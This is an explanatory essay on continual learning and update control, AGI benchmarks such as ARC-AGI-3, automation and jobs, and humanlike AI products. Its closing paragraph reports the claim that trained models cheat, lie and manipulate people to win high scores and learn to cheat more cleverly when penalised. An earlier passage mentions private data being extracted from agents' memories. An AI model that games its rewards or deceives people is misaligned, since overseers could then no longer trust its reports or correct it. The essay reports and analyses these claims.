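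Developers can also limit how often updates happen, how far they move the weights and which examples they use. Google's Sleep method updates a block of weights after a set number of tokens, so a developer who wanted to run a test before an update would have to add one to the schedule. The simplest limit is to keep new information out of the weights. Abbas and colleagues suggest first putting it in an external store, watching how the system uses it, and moving only what proves stable into the weights. These moves would be rare and would follow regression tests.

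Some designs pair a model with a separate memory store, an arrangement taken from complementary learning systems theory, which describes fast and slow memory in the brain. Its main advantage for safety is that an operator can open the store and delete an entry, which has no obvious counterpart in the brain. The store also needs protection, because researchers have extracted private data from agents' memories.

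If a bad update gets through, the developer can roll back to a saved version. This erases everything the model has learned since that version, and it can't undo actions the model has already taken. Behdin and colleagues recommend a fallback policy that operators can switch on if the learner behaves unexpectedly. Lyft's engineers wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that updates itself. They compared policies by alternating between them in live use before introducing the new one everywhere.

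People can feasibly approve every update to a model that changes once a month. At Cursor's pace, they would have to approve 12 to 16 updates a day, and a company with separate weights for each client would need far more approvals. At those rates, people can realistically approve only the procedure for making updates.

### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must apply to the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That works for fixed software but is slow for software that could improve with every new batch of patient data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes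 described in the plan without a new application.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe the changes they plan, provide a protocol for making them and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol has to explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against criteria fixed beforehand and deliver the update. For example, the maker of a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, but any change outside the plan may need a new application.

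This approach would be harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. The X-ray program has one intended use, and doctors can establish whether a patient had pneumonia. Nobody can list in advance everything an assistant might learn from its users, and many of its answers have no agreed measure of harm. A developer could still write a plan for a narrower kind of update, such as learning one client's document formats, and specify the safety tests the new version must pass.

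Fan and colleagues' experiment has part of this structure, because their software checks each edit on problems that the model cannot see or use. But the model then decides whether to submit the edit. Under a plan like the FDA's, people would set the pass mark before the session began, and the tests would have to cover safety as well as mathematics.

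## Human abilities as the definition and test of general intelligence

Tests influence what researchers build as well as what developers release. In March 2026 Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five abilities: learning, attention, social cognition, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, explain that the company had listed ten abilities based on research on people, and that these five had the largest gaps in testing. They present the list as a hypothesis about what machines will need. But once researchers can score machines on attention, developers will probably try to raise the score, even if the hypothesis is wrong.

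### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It measures this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities.

CHC theory comes from factor analysis, in which psychologists give many people many tests and look for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on tests of factual knowledge, but are no quicker than others at spotting identical symbols. The analysis then assigns the vocabulary and knowledge tests to one ability and the symbol test to another. A century of such studies led to a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom.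 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from that list.

They ended up with ten abilities worth 10 points each, so that 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
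| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
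| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick out the largest of several numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 57, 30 points more than GPT-4, but got no points for storing new memories. It also got none for avoiding invented facts, which is counted under retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues still list only these two models on their project page, so this score is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

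Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition is about human-level AI, but they also ask for something closer to human-like AI. They want to know whether a machine has the underlying abilities that people have or relies on "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. Their main example is using a very long context window in place of long-term memory. They object that this is inefficient and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If so, the workaround falls short of human-level ability on those tasks, whatever one thinks about human memory. If a more efficient workaround succeeded, a test of human-level ability would have to accept it.

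### Adding up the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which adds the ten scores and divides by ten. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets excellence in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, does not. For a machine with nine abilities at 100 per cent and one at zero, the two formulas give

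(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 per cent

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0 per cent

The choice of formula determines which improvement pays off. With the scores in the table, the results are as follows:

| GPT-5's abilities | Arithmetic mean (%) | Geometric mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | 57 | 0 |
| Speed raised from 30 to 60 per cent | 60 | 0 |
| Memory storage raised from 0 to 30 per cent | 60 | 54 |
| Storage and retrieval counted as one ability, at 20 per cent | 61 | 54 |

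A developer who wants to raise the arithmetic mean may as well work on speed, but the geometric mean will stay at zero until memory storage improves.

The last row of the table reveals a different problem. McGrew's list counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas *A Definition of AGI* counts them as two. Merging them makes GPT-5's geometric mean jump from 0 to 54 per cent without any change in the model. (McGrew is one of the paper's authors, so there is presumably a psychological reason for the split.)

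Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5 instead of zero, because he replaces every zero with one millionth. Replacing them with 1 per cent would have given about 39 per cent. His preferred measure averages over a family of means, from the arithmetic to the harmonic, which weak abilities lower even more than they lower the geometric mean. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24. In support, he notes that 24 is closer than the arithmetic mean to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which its best version scored about 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, since a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

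His better argument is that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one holds back the rest. Poor working memory, for instance, limits how well a person reasons. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage, so how much a missing ability holds back a machine depends on the task. Lack of memory storage limits an assistant that has to learn a client's habits, but not a program that solves separate equations.

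Equal weights are also a problem for abilities further down the list. Planning is worth one point out of 100, apparently the same as each of the ten small tests of speed. In one of those tests, the machine uses a mouse to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system that retains nothing between sessions can still add nine points to its total by scoring 90 per cent on speed.

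Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They say that other weights could be reasonable, that a machine with 90 per cent overall and no memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and that people should therefore report all ten scores. But their abstract gives the totals, which are easier to repeat than the full set of scores.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A test of skill at chess or mathematics shows what a system can do, but not how much practice it needed. AlphaGo Zero, for example, reached its level at Go only after millions of games.

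To compare two learners fairly, a tester has to know what each already knew. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that need only "core knowledge", the basic expectations about the world that psychologists find in young infants. Lake and colleagues had also drawn on infants' understanding of objects and on people's ability to learn from a few examples, but they were mainly interested in how to build machines that learn like people. Chollet used the same psychology to write a test. A machine can pass it by any method, so it does not have to learn as people do.

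In his first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first set.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, describes how the tests steered research. A 2024 contest with over $1 million in prizes drew 1,430 teams. The most successful new technique was test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. It reached 53.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation suspects that large models have since seen so many similar puzzles in training that they need less skill at learning new ones. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code for each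 colour in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's third test replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. The designers allow objects that persist and collide, simple geometry, intuitive physics such as gravity, and things that seem to pursue goals. They exclude words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

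The score depends on the number of actions the player needs. For each level,

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. If people need 10 actions and a machine needs 20, the machine scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. Suppose that people need 10 actions on each of five levels, and that a machine needs 10 on the first two and 20 on the next two, then fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

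(1 × 100 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32 per cent

Without squaring, it would be 43. The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human play from wasteful play.

#### What "human" means in the score

The foundation writes that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed it. Different people may have completed different games, so it doesn't follow that any one person can solve them all. The number of "human actions" for a level is roughly the median among only the people who completed that level.

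A score of 100 per cent is therefore well above what an ordinary tester achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but its estimate is plausible given how the foundation set the baseline.

#### Scores in 2026

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private set of 55 games, which the foundation uses to rank commercial models. For the next releases, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8 per cent.

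OpenAI attributed part of that result to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. In long games it also dropped the oldest moves from the context window. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and received a summary of whatever no longer fitted. On the public games, which are easier, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

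The foundation now reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

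| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

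Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The foundation wants to compare companies under the same conditions, and thinks that a future AGI should manage with its own notes. The Provider Adapter seems closer to a fair comparison with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move in a game. It gave Astra no outside tools and no advice about the games. By contrast, a harness written for particular games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

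With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

The result holds only for efficiency in actions, because the score does not count how much a model computes between moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Brooks had wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, and people were still well ahead by that standard.

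#### After the test

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has this ability, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of what people learn to do.

Its tests also cannot show how close machines are to people overall. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Machines score low on such a test at first because its designers look for machines' weaknesses. The test helps researchers decide what to work on next, but a score of 0.5 per cent in March did not mean that machines had 0.5 per cent of human intelligence. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. These would not be easy for humans, so ordinary people could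 hardly supply the baseline.

### Comparing machines with a sample of people

The framework behind Google DeepMind's contest tries to use people more carefully. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, add perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), memory, reasoning and problem solving to the five abilities in the contest. They propose three steps:

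1. Test a system on many tasks for each ability, with unpublished questions and an outside check on the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each ability, report the percentage of these people that the system outperforms.

This avoids two of the problems above. People who fail a task stay in the comparison, and there is no overall score, so nobody has to choose between arithmetic and geometric means. The framework also measures only what a system achieves, not how.

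The framework still needs a standard for judging a whole profile. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many real situations. Most people would not pass that test. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. The abilities tend to go together, so the share must be higher, but it can't exceed half. The framework also has no results yet, since the three profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems.

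The two lists of ten abilities also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a full ability, while Burnell and colleagues want to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues list social cognition as its own ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several others. Both teams started from research on people, so the choice of abilities evidently still depends a good deal on the judgement of whoever writes the list.

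### Do human tests suit machines?

CHC theory describes differences among people. Factor analysis can show that two skills vary together, but not why, and a machine may have one without the other. The online essay *Continual Learning - The Missing Piece of AGI* calls the theory a map of how test scores vary together and says it does not explain how the abilities arise. Language models' abilities also vary together to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many of them rise with the amount of computing used for pretraining. But the effect of computing gives no reason to expect these abilities to fall into the same ten divisions as in people.

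Memory is a good example. GPT-5's score of zero gave researchers who were already pushing for continual learning a number to cite, and the essay says that it "puts continual learning back in the spotlight". But the essay distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. Many of the storage tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues list ask for a fact from an earlier conversation, such as an address or the ending of a story. A frozen model with well-organised notes could answer these, so if graders accepted the notes, its score would rise even though it had not learned to do anything better.

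The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of two ways to underrate a machine by judging it on human terms. A tester may overlook a side condition that keeps the machine from using an ability it has, or may conclude that the machine lacks an ability because it solves the task in an unfamiliar way. The discarded reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of the first mistake. Calling a long context window a "contortion" risks the second, unless the objection is based on tasks where the workaround fails.

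Tests designed for people can also overrate machines. An intelligence test can sample just a few tasks because a person who can do them can usually do similar ones. A model trained on nearly identical questions may answer correctly without having the wider ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to guard against this, and Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping them secret. Both precautions are sensible, but they address only familiarity with the questions. A task that measures attention in people may still not measure anything similar in a machine.

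Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for artificial systems, and that these systems probably have processes people lack. Tests based on a list of human abilities can't reveal those processes, however good the tests are.

### AGI as a goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to general intelligence as a goal, as well as to the tests for it. In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), they argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about values that people ought to discuss openly. They want researchers to pursue several more specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

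People disagree about what AGI means. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI with the abilities of an educated adult, and the ARC Prize Foundation defines it as AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. Patel's definition is AI that can do 95 per cent of knowledge work. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a definition based on $100 billion in profit. A system could meet one of these definitions and fail the others, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses.

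*A Definition of AGI* itself contains a good argument for more specific goals. It lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can create a pandemic pathogen and AI that can attack power grids. A government that waited for a high AGI score before it acted could miss both.

None of this makes human abilities useless as a guide. Hendrycks and colleagues start from people because they are "the only existing example of general intelligence". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychologists settled the CHC abilities before the current argument about AI. A company can't quietly drop memory from the list because its model has none. (It could still argue for different weights or easier versions of the tests, which researchers had to choose specifically for AI.)

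The defence supports the list of abilities better than the total score. A single example shows that some combination of abilities is enough for general intelligence, but it can't show which of them are necessary or how much each should count. When a machine scores zero on a human ability, researchers still have to find out which tasks it fails as a result. For memory storage, Patel had described some of those tasks months before anyone published the score of zero.

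## Imitating workers or complementing them

Tests of general intelligence usually use human performance as the target. Some economists and designers think this makes machines less useful and weakens workers, and they often trace the practice to Alan Turing's imitation game.

### The imitation game as a target

In Turing's 1950 paper, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes.

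Designing a machine to win Turing's imitation game can mean making it slower and less accurate, because an instant correct answer to a large sum would reveal that it was a machine. In one of his sample exchanges, the player has to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing meant the imitation game as a thought experiment and never meant anyone to build machines to pass it. Turing had been happy with chess as a first test of machine intelligence, but turned to conversation because critics dismissed chess as bound by rules. He also ruled out machines engineered specifically to pass, saying in 1951 that arranging a machine's education to produce a fixed result would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine".

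Gonçalves blames the misreading on Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist with scripted prompts. From the early 1990s, an annual contest called the Loebner Prize rewarded similar chatbots, and PC Therapist won the first three contests. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged Loebner to end the contest. Minsky and John McCarthy never planned to run Turing's test themselves. They took from Turing only the broader goal of making machines do what we would call intelligent in a person. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson attacks this broader goal.

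### "The Turing Trap"

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, accepts that machines with human abilities could bring enormous wealth. His worry is about who would get it:

1. A machine that does what a worker already does can replace the worker. A machine that lets people do something new makes them more valuable, as a bulldozer does for someone who had only a shovel.
2. Workers whom an employer can't replace can insist on a share of what they produce. Much of their power comes from knowledge in their heads, which nobody else can own. Once a machine holds that knowledge, a company can own it and copy it.
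3. Wealth then collects with the owners of the machines, and political power tends to follow. A government could share out the proceeds, but people whom the economy no longer needs would struggle to stop a later government from taking their share away.

The losers are trapped because they have no way to improve their position. Brynjolfsson thinks three groups push towards this trap more than they should. Researchers like to copy human abilities because a person's ability proves that the task is possible. Managers can replace a worker with a machine in a single task without reorganising the firm, and labour is the largest cost in almost every budget. US policymakers favour capital through tax law, which in 2021 set a top federal rate of 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

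He also argues that imitation is the less valuable goal. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but their health and living standards would have remained far below ours. Most of the value created since then came from new goods, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

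This argument is convincing for machines that copy a fixed list of jobs, but less so for a machine with the full range of human ability, because it could also invent things, which is how people got from clay pots to antibiotics.

Brynjolfsson's warning about "human-like" AI is really about human-level systems. A self-service till can replace a cashier without thinking like one.

Gonçalves objects to the distinction between replacing workers and augmenting them. Brynjolfsson's model of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of replacing its cashiers with robots. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the machines in its warehouses augment the workers or the other way round.

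### One worker's loss, another's opening

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) use a model to make the same objection. In it, a job has two tasks, and each unit of output requires one unit of each. Specialists can do both tasks. Other workers do the second just as well but are hopeless at the first. Suppose there are two other workers for every specialist, everyone works two hours, and anyone can earn 0.3 an hour outside the industry.

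Without AI, firms hire only specialists. Each spends an hour on each task and produces 1 unit, so a specialist earns at most 1 and everybody else earns 0.6 elsewhere. Now let an AI system do the first task for 0.2 per unit. Any worker can spend both hours on the second task. Splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes some effort, say 30 per cent, so each worker produces 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 units. The AI costs 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28, which leaves

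1.4 − 0.28 = 1.12

for each worker, if competition between firms passes all of it on in wages. The machine imitates the specialists' rarest skill, yet the other workers nearly double their income and the gap between the two groups disappears.

The result depends on the price of AI. If AI costs 0.4 per unit, the bill for it doubles to 0.56, leaving each worker 1.4 − 0.56 = 0.84, less than a specialist could earn before. In an industry that employed only specialists, adopting AI at that price would cut wages, and even the threat of adopting it could weaken the specialists' position in pay talks. A seller without competitors could also raise the price to about 0.57, which would put the other workers back at 0.6. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have that much market power.

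Their best-known example is the London taxi driver, who used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. With digital maps and ride-hailing apps, almost anyone with a car can now do the job without that training. Taxi drivers' wages fell. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone. But a count of drivers includes people who work a few hours a week, so it does not show how good the new work is.

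Translation is a clearer example, in which machine translation raised exports by sellers on eBay by 17.5 per cent, although translators probably lost work. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that computers and the internet did what Brynjolfsson recommends, giving people abilities they had never had, but still widened inequality because educated workers were best placed to use them.

They show that automation can help most workers, but not that it usually does. This is enough to establish that a system's resemblance to a person does not settle who gains. That depends more on whose skill the machine makes cheap, and on who lacked that skill but can now do the work without it.

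### Young workers since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) later looked for effects in payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. The records covered a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).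 A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work. "The Turing Trap" would predict this pattern. However, the measure comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, so the comparison involves the same family of models in both groups. The difference lies in the job and how people use the model, which fits Agrawal and colleagues' view that an engineer can't ensure augmentation through a system's design alone.

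The same data raise a problem for one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, a study of a call centre where software suggested replies to agents in real time. The software raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices and less skilled agents, while the best agents gained little. But customer service is one of the two occupations that SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, singles out for falling employment among young workers, though one might expect employers to want more beginners after such gains. A tool can help the beginners who have a job while reducing the number a firm needs.

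Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. They used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home. Looked at separately, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either AI or remote work went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. This is plausible, according to The Irish Times (2026), because beginners need more supervision and learn by watching senior colleagues, and both are harder at a distance.

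The timing only partly supports the remote-work explanation. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so the chatbot can't have started it. But the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, long after offices had emptied, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that it persists when they control for remote work. Both explanations could be right. As Forked Lightning's title suggests, remote work may have broken junior jobs into separate written tasks that a language model could then take over.

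Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll sample. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has yet shown convincingly how much of the gap it caused.

They also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. Dwarkesh Patel complained that a released model can't acquire much the same practical knowledge on the job. If continual learning lets models acquire it, experienced workers may lose the protection it gives them.

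### People and machines as a team

If complementing people is the better goal, teams of people and AI systems should do well. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI system alone, whichever was better.

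| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |

The two examples fit a general pattern. Teams gained when the person was better at the task than the machine, and lost when the machine was better. Someone who knows birds can presumably tell when the machine has got one wrong, while someone who can't spot a fake review is also poor at deciding when to overrule the machine. The losses were mainly in making decisions. Teams did better at creating text or images, though few of the experiments covered that.

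Most of these systems were far weaker than current ones. If the pattern still holds, human involvement will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves. That would make it less likely that people will stay indispensable by checking a machine's work on tasks it does better than they do.

In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson argued instead that researchers get systems that work badly with people because they nearly always test systems without people. They proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and are scored as a pair. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a human player with a computer. Developers who wanted a high score would then have a reason to build models that explain their answers, indicate uncertainty and produce work that is easy to check.

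Testing people and AI as a team is a sensible addition to existing tests, since most people use AI alongside their own judgement. It costs more, because every new model needs fresh participants, and the results depend on who takes part. It also needs both of the baselines that Vaccaro and her colleagues used, people alone and the AI alone. On the hotel reviews, the team scored 69 per cent, which was better than people alone (55 per cent) but worse than the AI alone (73 per cent).

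A good team score would not protect jobs either. A person with a very good assistant may do the work of five, and whether the other four keep their jobs depends on how much more of the product customers want. In Brynjolfsson's example of a good outcome, the jet engine made flights cheaper, which raised demand so much that airlines needed more pilots.

### Tools, and a task with nobody to imitate

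In 2020, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, made a similar distinction between two goals of AI research, emulating people and building useful applications. He thought designers too often used the first as a guide to the second. He favored powerful tools and appliances that users control over teammates and humanoid robots. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself but lets the user choose the picture.

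Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, cites Shneiderman among critics who fear that people will lose oversight and control if they treat AI as a teammate. Xu responds that newer systems can be both tool and collaborator, provided that people keep the final authority. This is harder to achieve than to specify in a framework, since people in the hotel-review experiment had the final authority and used it badly.

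AlphaFold shows how far a system can get on a task that no human performs. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Laboratories can find the shape by experiment, but a single protein may take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratories had already worked out, so that it could predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind contest in 2020, the organisers compared its predictions with unpublished experimental results, and its median score was 92.4 out of 100. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for over 200 million proteins.

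No biologist could look at a sequence and write down the shape to that accuracy, so there was nobody to imitate and no human score to beat. Biologists got a new instrument, which is what Brynjolfsson means by augmentation. (Even so, it saved some laboratories the work of determining structures, so Agrawal and colleagues could fairly call part of it automation.)

But AlphaFold had an advantage that few projects share. A protein's shape doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and decades of experiments had supplied examples to learn from. The only measure of whether a legal letter or lesson plan is useful is people's opinion. Researchers often copy human performance because they have no other measure, and telling them to aim at something more useful doesn't give them one.

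### Products that seem human

A company can also make a product *seem* human by giving it a name or a chatty tone, whatever its abilities. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues at Google asked 30 US technology workers about this, including engineers, designers, product managers, writers and policy analysts. They held seven focus groups in October and November 2023 and sorted the workers' concerns into six hazards.

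| Hazard | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Extra work | An analyst left her job because realistic forged documents were arriving faster than the company could cope with |
| Misplaced trust | Fluent answers make mistakes harder to notice |
| Believable fakes | Advice to look for typing errors no longer helps people to spot a scam |
| Worse contact between people | A researcher now has to convince the people she interviews that she isn't a machine |
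| Uneven knowledge of AI | Users who know little about AI think a system is smarter than it is |
| Replacement | Writers feared for their jobs, and for students who never learn to write |

One engineer received a Linux command that would have been "horribly dangerous" to run, and thought the answer's human manner was misleading. People's concerns were closely related to their jobs. Policy workers made 27 of the 35 remarks about fraud and abuse.

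These are the impressions of a small group, gathered within a year of ChatGPT's release, and they don't show how often any of the harms occur. The participants also meant very different things by "humanlike", from apologies to common comma mistakes. One included AlphaGo's unexpected moves, which didn't seem human at all to many Go players. The right remedy depends on which meaning is intended. Removing the apologies and the first name may reduce misplaced trust, but it would do nothing about forged documents, which are dangerous because they are well made.

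In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection on machines that reason about other minds, editors Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) suggest that human-like social intelligence perhaps shouldn't be the ultimate engineering goal for AI. They think dropping that goal might reduce people's tendency to see AI as a person, as far as that is possible with something that produces human language.

A designer in the focus groups offered a more practical version of the idea. Her company had found in its research that users wanted to type requests as they would to a person, but had little interest in humanlike replies. A product built on that finding would accept a request in ordinary words and return a table, a draft or a list of sources, without a human persona.

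## Two routes to safer AI: copy more of the human mind, or less

Removing a chatbot's persona changes how people see it but not the underlying system. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

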